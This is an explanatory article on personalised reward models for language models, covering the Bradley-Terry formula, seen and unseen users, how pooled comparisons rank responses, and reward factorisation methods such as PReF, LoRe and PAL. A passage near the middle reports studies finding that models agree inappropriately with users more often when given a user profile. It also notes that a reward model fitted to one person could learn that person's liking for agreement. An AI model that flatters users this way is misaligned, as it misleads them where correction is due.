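# Aligning language models to individual users: inferring personal preferences from little data, for seen and unseen users

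## What is a personalised reward model, and who are its seen and unseen users?

Personalised alignment means trying to make a language model respond to each person the way that person prefers. Companies that build chat assistants train them partly on people's judgements of which responses are better. They normally pool those judgements, so someone who likes terse answers and someone who wants every step explained get an assistant with the same habits. Personalised methods try to infer what each person prefers, often from fewer than ten of that person's past choices, and adjust the responses to match. Many do this with a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score.

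### Comparisons, scores and the Bradley-Terry formula

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model towards the responses that score well.

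Reward models are trained on preference comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person chose. Developers collect choices because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between people and language models. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The chosen answer was correct here, but both answers in a comparison may be wrong, because "chosen" only means better than the alternative on the screen, as Lambert points out.

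A reward model is usually a language model too, except that its last layer outputs a single number instead of a prediction of the next token. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to response y when the prompt is x. To turn scores into predicted choices, researchers mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

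The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose response A scores 3 and response B scores 2. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% probability that the person will choose A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −1 gives 27%.

In training, the developer starts from the recorded choices and uses the formula to look for scores that make them probable. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the other one's. When the model scores A 1 point above B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty.

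The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so a score on its own carries no information. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one prompt whose two responses score 101 and 100 and another whose responses score 1 and 0. The model makes the same prediction about both pairs.

### Adding the user

Developers train a shared reward model on everyone's comparisons pooled together, with no information about who is asking. If the model predicts a 73% chance that A is preferred to B, that could mean that 73 people in 100 firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B, or that everybody wavers and picks A about three times in four. The pooled probability is an average over users, and fitting it discards the variation between them, as *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows formally.

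A personalised reward model keeps the formula and changes what goes into the score. As Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, write it, r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u), where u stands for the user, and the prediction becomes

P(user u prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u))

The same two responses can now have a gap of +1 for one person and −1 for another. The training data needs only a small addition, a label on each comparison showing which rater made it. The label need not identify anyone by name, and Barreto and colleagues note that whoever collected the comparisons already had this information.

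The information a system has about u varies. It may have only an account number. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in which each participant's identifier points to an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training to help predict that participant's choices. The system may also have text about the person. Before they talked to any model, PRISM's participants filled in a survey that asked them to describe in their own words how an AI should behave. One comparison condition in PRISM-X puts a summary of such material into the prompt. According to Kirk and colleagues, deployed assistants typically personalise in roughly this way, by adding user context to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation). Or the system may have a history of what someone has written but no record of their choices. *Rethinking Personalized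 Generation (2026)* describes a ranking model that uses a content profile of the user and no preference comparisons.

Personalised reward models mostly start from comparisons, which is reasonable because people can nearly always point to the response they prefer but often cannot say why. What they do say may also be a poor guide to what they choose. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed participants on how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, then asked after each conversation how much the same qualities had mattered in their choice of model. The two sets of answers correlated only weakly. The researchers suspect that the topics, the models on offer or the task design may explain part of this, so the weak correlation is not enough to conclude that people misjudge their own preferences. Still, a system that relied on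 the survey alone would have missed much of what influenced people's choices in the conversations.

### One user, from first comparison to test score

A hypothetical user, Hanne, has made fourteen comparisons. Five go into her reference set, which the system uses to infer what she likes (some papers call it the support set). The other nine stay hidden until the test. The two groups must not overlap, because a system already given Hanne's choice on a test pair could repeat it.

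In the reference set, Hanne chose the shorter answer to four prompts, which were about descaling a kettle, what to see in Porto, a spreadsheet formula and bread that would not rise. She chose the longer answer to the fifth, which asked for a condolence note. A personalised reward model uses these five comparisons to infer a description of her. In many methods, this description is a short list of numbers that measure how much she cares about each of several qualities.

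The models are then tested on the hidden prompts. The first prompt is about how to get red wine out of a carpet, and it has a long answer and a short one. A shared reward model might score the long answer 1 point higher, which gives the short one a 27% chance of being chosen. Suppose the personalised model, given the reference set, scores the short answer 0.5 higher, which gives it a 62% chance. Hanne chose the short answer, so only the personalised model got this comparison right.

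Pairwise accuracy is the share of such hidden comparisons in which the model gives the response the user chose a higher score than the other. If the personalised model orders six of Hanne's nine pairs correctly, its pairwise accuracy for her is 67%, where guessing would give 50% on average. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5. Accuracy for a single person is very noisy. Someone tossing a coin for each of nine pairs would get six or more right about a quarter of the time, so 67% for Hanne alone is very weak evidence that the model predicts her choices better than chance. Researchers therefore report averages over many users.

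Hanne is a seen user if some of her comparisons were in the data that trained the reward model, in which case the test uses other comparisons of hers. She is an unseen user if none of them were, so the system has to infer her preferences afterwards from the reference set. In the method from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), the system stores a seen user's numbers during training and looks them up later. It has to work out an unseen user's numbers after training, using a scoring model whose parameters her choices never influenced.

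This gives three situations, which are easy to run together because authors use the words differently.

When a model successfully applies what it has learned about its raters to new prompts from the same people, Barreto and colleagues call this intra-user generalisation. The human experiment in PRISM-X involved such known users. Its 530 participants had all given ratings for the original dataset, and two years later they returned to talk to a model trained on those ratings.

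In research on personalised reward models, an "unseen user" is usually a new user who arrives with a few comparisons. Xu and colleagues call this few-shot personalisation. The number of comparisons varies widely between studies. In Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM, an unseen user has 9.6 reference comparisons on average, while Dong and colleagues test adaptation to new users with 30, 100 and 300. A method that does well with 300 comparisons may not help Hanne, who has far fewer.

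If a new user has no preference data, the system has to fall back on something generic. The fine-tuned model in PRISM-X has an extra embedding for this purpose, trained on everyone's choices at once. Kirk and colleagues call it the embedding for "unseen users", so in their usage the phrase means people for whom the model has no preference data. In effect, these users get unpersonalised responses from the shared model.

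### From a score to a response

A reward model scores responses but doesn't write them, so it has to be used with a language model. One way is fine-tuning, which changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A second is best-of-N, which generates N responses to the same prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. The third is reward-guided decoding, which uses the reward model to influence the choice of each token as the language model generates the response.

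Fine-tuning is the standard choice when everyone shares one reward model, but doing it separately for each person takes far more computation. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, has to repeatedly generate new responses, score them, update the model and estimate how much reward to expect. Liu and colleagues list this heavy computation among its main drawbacks. With a million users, a developer would have to repeat this training a million times, and again whenever the underlying model changed. Storing the models would also take a lot of space. The base model in PRISM-X has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a million full copies would need 16 petabytes. Small add-on modules need much less storage, but each still needs its own training run.

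Best-of-N and reward-guided decoding avoid this, because all users can share one language model and only the reward differs between them. However, both methods need extra computation each time someone asks a question. In Lee and colleagues' best-of-N test, for instance, the system wrote eight responses to show one. Working out a new user's numbers is quick by comparison, taking about 114 milliseconds per person with the slowest method they timed.

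A developer could also train a separate reward model for each user, which would in theory be ideal given enough comparisons from each. Dong and colleagues found this a strong baseline, but for their dataset of human judgements on summaries, they selected the five annotators who had contributed the most. Few chat assistant users will ever supply that much data.

### How little data a real person provides

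PRISM gives a realistic idea of how much data each user might provide. Of its 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to talk to the models and produced 8,011 conversations, an average of 5.7 each. Participants were paid £9 an hour, and the survey and conversations together took 70 minutes on average. Ordinary users, who aren't paid, have less reason to rate responses.

A conversation yields more than one comparison, because participants rated up to four responses to their opening message and two at each later turn, and conversations averaged 3.4 turns. Lee and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-rated responses at each turn. This gave unseen users about 19 comparisons each, roughly half for the reference set and half for the test. That count somewhat overstates the information in the data, because several of the comparisons come from the same conversation on the same subject. After the first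 turn, both responses also come from the same model, so they are more alike and participants' ratings of them are closer.

Other datasets have far more comparisons per person. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of human judgements on summaries of Reddit posts, which includes 40 annotators with about 3,750 comparisons each. To imitate the limited feedback that real users give, the paper cuts the training data to 100 or 150 comparisons for each seen user and 50 for each unseen one. Fifty is still about five times as many as the average unseen user in PRISM has.

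## Why is aligning a model to one user different from aligning it to a population?

A developer who pools everyone's comparisons gets far more data than any one person can supply, but the resulting model can no longer give different people different responses. How much this limitation matters depends on how people disagree.

### Choosing before or after the user is known

Suppose that, for a certain prompt, 60% of users always prefer response A and 40% always prefer response B. A model that doesn't distinguish between users does best by always giving A, which suits 60% of them. If it instead gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, the probability that a random user gets the response they prefer falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that distinguishes between the two groups can give every user the response they prefer.

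Barreto and colleagues generalise this with a game that also covers users who don't always prefer the same response. A player picks response A or B, a user is then drawn at random, and the player wins if that user prefers the pick. The player's best strategy is to pick the response that users prefer on average, which wins with probability max(E[p], 1 − E[p]), where p is the probability that a given user prefers A and E is the average over users. In a second version, the player sees the user before picking and can win with probability E[max(p, 1 − p)]. This is never lower, because the player can still make the same pick for everyone and change it only for users who lean the other way.

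When a model chooses between two responses, personalisation helps only if users have different favourites. Suppose 60% of users choose response A nine times in ten and the rest choose it two times in ten. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone can match the user's choice 62% of the time, while one that knows which group the user belongs to can match it 86% of the time. If the second group instead chose A six times in ten, both models would always predict A and be right 78% of the time. The groups would still differ in how strongly they prefer A, but that wouldn't change the best prediction for either group.

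The game also gives the player each user's true p, which a real system has to estimate. In the 60/40 case, a system that guesses each user's group and acts on the guess must be right more than 60% of the time to beat a model that always gives A.

### Pooled comparisons rank responses by win rate

When there are more than two responses, a shared model has to rank them all. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average probability of winning when a random user compares it with another response. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model flexible enough to give any response any score.

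The result follows from how training fits the Bradley-Terry formula to data. If we ignore a small penalty on large scores, training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its recorded win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response that won more often must end up with the higher score.

The response with the highest win rate may not be most people's favourite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the example of five people ranking colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across all pairwise comparisons, red wins seven times, blue six and green two, so the shared model would favour red, although three of the five like blue best. This differs from the bias towards the majority that papers on personalisation often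 describe, such as Kim and Kim's *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

The blue supporters could fix this by falsely claiming to like red least. Blue would still win six comparisons, but red would win only four. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooling gives raters this incentive to misreport. If a model learns only one person's preferences, misreporting them mostly gets that person worse responses.

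Win rates also give little information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula according to their own utilities (numbers for how much they value each response). Suppose that 60% of users value A 2 points above B, and 40% value B 4 points above A. Under this assumption, the first group chooses A with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.02. The pooled probability of choosing A is 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.54, so the shared model scores A higher. But B has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 points.

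The strength of the second group's preference barely affects the pooled probability of choosing A, because its members already choose B 98% of the time. If they valued B 8 points above A, that probability would only fall from 0.536 to 0.529, while B's lead in average utility would grow from 0.4 to 2. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' own model, people always choose the option they value more, so the pooled probability would be 0.6 regardless of the size of the gaps.

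A better voting rule would recover only part of what pooling loses here. If each user's less preferred response is worth 0 points, giving everyone A averages 1.2 points per user, giving everyone B averages 1.6, and giving each group its favourite averages 2.8.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this could do harm. A chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training the chatbot on all users' pooled feedback makes it mention the grants less. Most users avoid a minor annoyance, but low-income students miss information they need to pay for college.

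They also found a similar effect in a real dataset. Raters had judged half of it for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on prompts written to trick an assistant into harmful answers. The model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of prompts, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both halves. The two halves reflect different instructions to raters rather than different kinds of people, but the effect is the same because the pooled model had no access to the instructions.

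Win rates from pooled comparisons rank responses in the same order as average utility if individual departures from the average follow the same pattern for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average-utility ranking in every case from comparisons that don't record who made them. Gölz and colleagues quantify the worst-case loss. They let utilities run from 0 to 1 and use a parameter β for how reliably people choose what they value more. If each user supplies one comparison, then for any method there is some population in which the best possible average utility is at least about β/2 times what the method achieves. When β is 5, a user facing the largest possible gap in utility picks their favourite 99% of the time, and the factor is about 2.5. Typical populations may lose much less. Gölz and colleagues also note that many comparisons of the same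 responses by one person would reveal that person's utilities, up to a constant. Part of the missing information is therefore who made which choice, which a personalised model keeps.

### What changes when the target is one person

A developer who trains a shared model has to weigh people against each other, even if only by accepting the Borda count. That means comparing how strongly different people feel, which is hard to justify. The worked case above treated one group's 4 points as twice the other's 2. But these numbers come from applying the Bradley-Terry formula to how consistently people choose, so someone with a gap of 4 may care more or may just choose more carefully. A model of Hanne, the hypothetical user from the previous section, can give her the short answer without anyone working out whether she cares about brevity more than her neighbour cares about detail.

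Data is much scarcer when aligning a model to one user than to a population. Barreto and colleagues trained the shared part of their model on 60,829 comparisons. They then represented each new user by 32 weights on qualities that all users share, and fitted these weights to as few as 10 of that user's comparisons. Anyone's choices can improve the shared part, but Hanne's weights can be determined only from her own choices. One careless click would be a fifth of the evidence in Hanne's reference set, whereas it makes almost no difference among 60,829 comparisons.

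The two kinds of model also treat disagreement differently. When two raters choose differently between the same two responses, a shared model can only move its prediction towards 50%. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes fitting the average as treating human variation as noise instead of signal. A personalised model can use the disagreement to learn how the two raters differ. But some disagreement is noise, since the same person might choose differently tomorrow, and a personalised model can mistake that noise for a difference between the raters.

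Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for signs of unrecorded influences on people's choices with a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of a single score. The text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. A developer can use such a drop to detect that an influence exists, but it doesn't identify the influence or help the model decide which response to give to whom.

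A shared model mainly has to generalise to new prompts. A personalised model must also work for new people, and more data from the same raters only helps so much with that. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how far a model's average loss on its training data can be from its average loss across all users. The main term is

√(2g(W/n + B)/m)

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons from each, and g depends on how confident one wants to be. W measures how much the loss varies within a user, and B how much it varies between users. Collecting more comparisons per rater shrinks only W/n, but recruiting more raters shrinks everything. Take a budget of 10,000 comparisons and suppose W and B are equal. With 1,000 raters making 10 comparisons each, this term is about nine and a half times smaller than with 10 raters making 1,000 each.

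A model must see more than one choice by the same person to learn which preferences go together. The bound doesn't account for this and, taken literally, favours a new rater for every comparison. It limits how misleading the training loss can be, but doesn't measure how well the model can predict.

The raters also need to be varied. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) analyses models in which all users share a set of learned qualities but weight them differently. If the users' weights are diverse enough to cover every direction that could change which response is best, a simple learner's total loss from poor recommendations stays bounded however long it runs; otherwise, the loss keeps growing. Roughly, if none of the raters cares about humour, the model can't learn to recognise it from their choices, and so can't tailor its responses to a new user who loves jokes.

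### When users agree

If everyone has the same preferences, the best personalised model makes the same predictions as the best shared one. Barreto and colleagues show that in this case the extra flexibility of personalisation can only loosen their bound on the model's error, so a personalised model may need more data to do equally well. For example, users who ask who South Africa's president is may want answers of different lengths, but they are all better off with the correct name.

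Filtering the data can also hide how much users agree. In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as stand-ins for users. These models often agreed because each had been trained on many people's pooled choices, so the researchers removed every comparison on which two or fewer of them differed from the majority. This is a sensible way to study disagreement, but the results describe contested comparisons, and in everyday use an assistant also gets many questions on which almost everyone wants the same thing.

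### Other ways to handle disagreement

Personalisation is only one response to the fact that people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralism, which would lead to different answers to a question like "Should cannabis be legalised?":

- Under Overton pluralism, the model sets out all the reasonable positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable.
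- Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from a specified perspective, such as a political philosophy or a religious tradition.
- Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as people in some reference population do. If 60% of them would say yes, so does the model, 60% of the time.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, with the user's own values as the perspective. The other two forms, Overton and distributional pluralism, don't require the model to know anything about the user. An Overton response gives Hanne the whole range of reasonable answers and lets her choose. This may be better than a tailored answer when she asks about cannabis, but it is tiresome when she asks how to descale a kettle. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating surveys but less suited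 to serving individuals. In the 60/40 example, sampling answers in proportion to their popularity suited only 52% of users.

Developers can also steer a model by group, for instance by country. This takes less data about each person, but Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can stereotype the people in them. Inferring preferences from someone's own choices reduces that risk, but it makes success harder to check, because a model that gives Hanne different responses from everyone else may still have misunderstood her. According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the test for steerable pluralism is whether the output is faithful to the specified perspective, not just whether it changes.

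Personal reward models can also serve a group. Sorensen and colleagues describe a jury-pluralistic benchmark, in which each juror has their own reward function and a welfare function combines the jurors' scores into one. The welfare function can be a plain average or give more weight to whoever is worst off. Everyone still gets the same response, but the developer openly chooses the voting rule instead of defaulting to the Borda count.

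### What should one user be able to get?

One argument for personalisation is that shared models aren't neutral. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a few paid raters shape a model for everyone. In one project they cite, roughly 20 workers supplied 80% of the feedback. On this view, developers already tailor their models, but to the raters rather than the users. In a later article, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), they argue that personalisation could give users more control and better serve people whose dialect, disability or culture shared models don't accommodate. They cite the WebGPT system, which put Western customs first when asked what a wedding looks like.

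The same article also lists risks. A system needs personal data to tailor its responses, and can use that data to profile people. Minorities may have to do most of the work of correcting the model, because the defaults fit them worst. Users may come to depend on an assistant that suits them too well. A model that learns what people like to hear may reinforce their biases.

Recent experiments support the last worry, at least for assistants that read a profile of the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models agreed with users more when given a memory profile. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement from particular synthetic personas. Across 14 models,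 placing the matching profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different persona also raised it, so some of the effect does not come from tailoring.

A reward model trained on one person's choices could also develop the same fault if that person tends to choose responses that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak tendency of this kind in three sets of human comparisons. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. But these figures are pooled across people, some of whom could strongly prefer agreement. A model personalised to one of them would learn that preference and predict their choices more accurately as a result.

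Kirk and colleagues want users to choose freely only within limits that others set. The law rules out material such as incitement to genocide, whatever the user prefers. Companies then add their own rules, so one may allow far-right or far-left models and another only centrist ones. Users decide the rest, such as length, tone and reading level. No one can override a rule from a higher level. In the 2023 version, the company that provides the model must enforce the legal limits, while either it or the company that builds an application on the model can add discretionary ones.

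This arrangement works best for responses that are harmful in themselves. Polarisation is harder to prevent because it can build up from thousands of tailored answers that are each lawful and inoffensive. The arrangement also leaves much of the middle ground to companies, which may profit from the dependency that Kirk and colleagues warn about. Their framework allows requirements as well as prohibitions, such as their example that a personalised model must present several viewpoints on contentious topics. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* also recommends that in political discussions, models recognise the user's views but introduce others where appropriate. Under such a rule, Hanne could have her answer on cannabis as short as she liked, but it would have to include the views she disagrees with.

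## How is a user's reward built from rewards shared by many users?

A personalised reward model can learn from everyone's comparisons to recognise qualities such as brevity or humour, and needs Hanne's own choices only to work out how much she cares about each. Reward factorisation divides the reward accordingly:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y)

Here φ is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs K numbers, one for each basis reward. The user weights w_u are K numbers that set how much each basis reward counts for user u. All users share the same φ, and only their weights differ.

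Three groups proposed this model at about the same time. Barreto and colleagues call it a reward-feature model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) calls its version PReF, and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is named after low-rank reward modelling.

### Two users, two responses

Suppose there are two basis rewards, brevity and detail, and someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Hanne gives brevity a weight of 0.8 and detail 0.2, while her neighbour does the reverse.

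| Response | Brevity | Detail | Hanne's reward | Neighbour's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Long answer | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Hanne's reward for the short answer is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, which is 1 point more than for the long one. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives a 73% probability that she chooses the short answer. Her neighbour's reward for the short answer is 2 points less than for the long one, so the probability is 12%. The basis rewards give each response the same scores for both people, so the ranking reverses only because their weights differ.

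The short answer scores 2 points higher on brevity and 3 points lower on detail, so anyone whose two weights add up to 1 will tend to prefer it if their brevity weight is above 0.6. Hanne's choice on this pair is therefore evidence about whether her brevity weight is above or below 0.6. Other pairs have other thresholds, so several choices together can narrow down her weights.

### Training the shared part and fitting a new user

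In practice, the basis rewards and the seen users' weights are both unknown when training starts, and nobody specifies qualities such as brevity and detail in advance. Training adjusts the basis rewards and weights together to reduce the usual penalty, −log σ(w_u · (φ(chosen) − φ(other))), averaged over the seen users' comparisons. Each comparison changes the weights of the person who made it and the basis rewards that everyone shares.

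For an unseen user, the system freezes φ. It computes the K gaps for each comparison in the reference set, then searches for the K weights that make the user's choices most probable. This is logistic regression, which is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a merely local optimum. The result is a point estimate, which can be far off when the reference set is small.

This works only if the training data records who made each comparison. Barreto and colleagues showed this with simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They trained an ordinary shared reward model, then refitted its last layer to each of 500 unseen users, using 10 comparisons per user. The refitted models predicted users' choices no better than the shared one. A reward-feature model with 32 basis rewards, trained on comparisons that identified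 the rater, predicted about 70% of choices correctly after being fitted to the same 10 comparisons per user. A model trained on pooled choices apparently doesn't learn the qualities on which people differ, so reweighting what it has learned doesn't help.

Each user adds very few parameters. Bose and colleagues start from an existing reward model and leave its parameters unchanged. This model turns each response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and each basis reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. With five basis rewards, the shared part has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 trainable parameters, and each user adds 5. For the 643 seen users in their version of PRISM, the total is 23,695. Giving each of these users a separate weighted sum would need 2.6 million parameters, and giving each a separate 8-billion-parameter model would need about 5 trillion. At two bytes per number, five weights for each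 of a million users take up 10 megabytes, while a million 8-billion-parameter models would take up 16 petabytes.

Needing less data matters more than needing less storage, because Hanne's five reference comparisons now have to determine 5 numbers instead of 4,096 or 8 billion.

The split also makes it easier to generate responses, because a developer can train one language model for each basis reward and combine the models using any user's weights. A new user therefore doesn't require a new model. Barreto and colleagues say this may be the main reason to prefer a linear reward model.

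### Filling in a table of users and responses

Factorisation comes from recommender systems. A film recommender's data can be laid out as a table of scores, with a row for each user and a column for each film. If a few patterns of taste explain everyone's scores, each row is a mixture of the same few basis rows, and the table has low rank. A handful of known scores in a row can then be enough to estimate that user's mixture and fill in the rest.

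A language model can produce too many responses to give each one a column, so Bose and colleagues replace the columns with the function φ, which can score a response that nobody has rated. They try between 2 and 50 basis rewards and keep the number that gives the best predictions on held-out data. Their training penalty averages over each user's comparisons first and then over users, so every user counts equally, however many comparisons they made.

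LoRe also requires each user's weights to be zero or positive and to sum to one. A user's gap between two responses is then a weighted average of the gaps on the basis rewards. This keeps the weights from becoming extreme, but it also means that if every basis reward favours response A, LoRe must predict that every user prefers A. PReF and the reward-feature model allow negative weights, so they can represent someone who dislikes what a basis reward measures. They also allow larger weights. Doubling all of a user's weights doesn't change the ranking of responses, but it raises a 73% prediction to 88%, which is useful for someone who has the same tastes as Hanne but chooses more consistently.

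PReF uses a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. A cell holds 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second. Most cells are empty. PReF fits weights and gaps so that their products, passed through σ, give the probabilities of these choices.

This training problem is not convex, because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown reward gaps. For example, with one user, one pair and one basis reward, a product of 1 might best fit the user's choices. A weight of 1 and a gap of 1 give this product, and so do a weight of −1 and a gap of −1. Halfway between these two solutions, both numbers are 0, which predicts a 50% chance of either choice and fits worse. In a convex problem, the halfway point would fit at least as well. With many users and pairs, there are many such separate solutions, some of them poor, and the result of training depends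 on where it starts.

Shenfeld and colleagues therefore get rough starting values for the weights and gaps by applying singular value decomposition, a standard technique for approximating a table by a few patterns, directly to the recorded choices. They train the neural network to reproduce these gaps, then adjust the network and the weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They also penalize large weights, because doubling every weight and halving every basis reward would leave all the predictions the same. Over ten training runs, leaving out either the decomposition or the penalty made the results vary more from run to run. Without the decomposition, the variation was especially large for new users.

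The decomposition needs several people to have compared the same two responses. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so their comparisons don't overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate PRISM participants, with 50 simulated users judging each pair. These comparisons, about 110,000 in total, fill only about 3% of the table of users and response pairs. Bose and colleagues train LoRe without this step and could use PRISM's original comparisons.

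### Ideal points and prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each response as a point in a learned space and gives each user an ideal point in that space. The closer a response is to the ideal point, the more the user is assumed to like it. An ideal point has as many coordinates as the space has dimensions, which is too many to learn from a few comparisons. PAL therefore learns K prototypes from the seen users and makes each user's ideal point a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. For a new user, it keeps the space and the prototypes fixed and fits only the K weights. A user with no comparisons can be given the seen users' average weights.

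This is closer to reward factorisation than it looks. Suppose the space has one dimension, the length ℓ of a response in hundreds of words, and a user's ideal length is a. The reward is

−(ℓ − a)² = −ℓ² + 2aℓ − a²

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison. The other two terms give the basis rewards −ℓ², which has the same weight for everyone, and 2ℓ, which has weight a. Chen and colleagues derive the same form in any number of dimensions if the map from responses into the space is linear. In a second version of PAL, the ideal depends on the prompt. Bose and colleagues note that this version is a special case of their own formula.

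PAL comes with a mathematical guarantee for unseen users, which applies to the version with a linear map. Apart from constants and logarithms, its expected loss exceeds that of the best model of the same form by at most about

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m)

where N is the number of seen users, m the number of comparisons from each user, D the number of dimensions in the embedding and K the number of prototypes. The first term is the error in the shared part, which more seen users can reduce but a new user's answers can't. The second is the error in the new user's weights. It depends on K and not on D, so a new user needs comparisons in proportion to the few prototypes and not to the many dimensions.

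The guarantee is more useful for showing how errors scale than for predicting their size. With an embedding of 1,000 numbers, the first term falls below 1 only when there are more than a million seen users. The loss in the theorem can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about the loss for a dataset like PRISM, which has about 1,400 raters.

### How quickly the fitted reward improves

Shenfeld and colleagues measured how PReF's predictions improve as a new user answers more questions. They used the simulated PRISM participants and a second dataset, Attributes, whose 84 simulated users each have two traits from seven opposed pairs, such as verbose or concise and formal or informal. They scored the predictions by AUC, on which random guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction 100%.

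PReF outperformed the shared reward model after a user had answered about five comparisons, and with fewer than ten its AUC was 10–15% higher. A separate model for each user did poorly with so few answers, because it had to learn from them what PReF had learned from everyone. Such a model needed more than 500 comparisons from one person to reach its full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF needed to match it. PReF also reduces the number of comparisons it needs by choosing which ones to ask for.

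The other methods show a similar pattern with their own simulated users. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments, 30 comparisons were enough to adapt well to a new user, and more helped only slightly. Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, in a version of the data where a majority of users always prefers the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. With 10 comparisons per unseen user, PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of their choices, close to the 92.8% for seen users.

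These are favourable conditions. In the Reddit data, a single trait decides every choice, so the system only has to work out which of two groups a person belongs to. PReF's Attributes users have two traits each. Real people also differ in ways that no predefined list covers, and their answers are less consistent. The curves show that systems with shared basis rewards need much less data when a few common qualities explain everyone's choices, but they don't show how often that is true of real people.

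With too few basis rewards, the model can't distinguish some users, but each one added means another weight to estimate from the same answers. On the simulated PRISM data, with 40 answers from each user, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little gain beyond six basis rewards. Barreto and colleagues warn that a very large model with very many basis rewards may in effect learn a separate reward model for each rater during training, which would leave its basis rewards of little use for anyone else.

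### Are tastes linear?

A user's reward is linear only in the weights, so it can still represent preferences that depend on a combination of features. For example, someone might enjoy jokes in short answers but not in long ones. Adding separate scores for jokes and length can't represent this, because the value of a joke depends on the length. But the basis rewards come from a neural network and can be as complicated as the training data supports, so one of them could score jokes in short answers specifically. A weighted sum can also represent someone who likes answers of about 120 words and finds both 20 and 500 annoying, as the ideal-length example showed.

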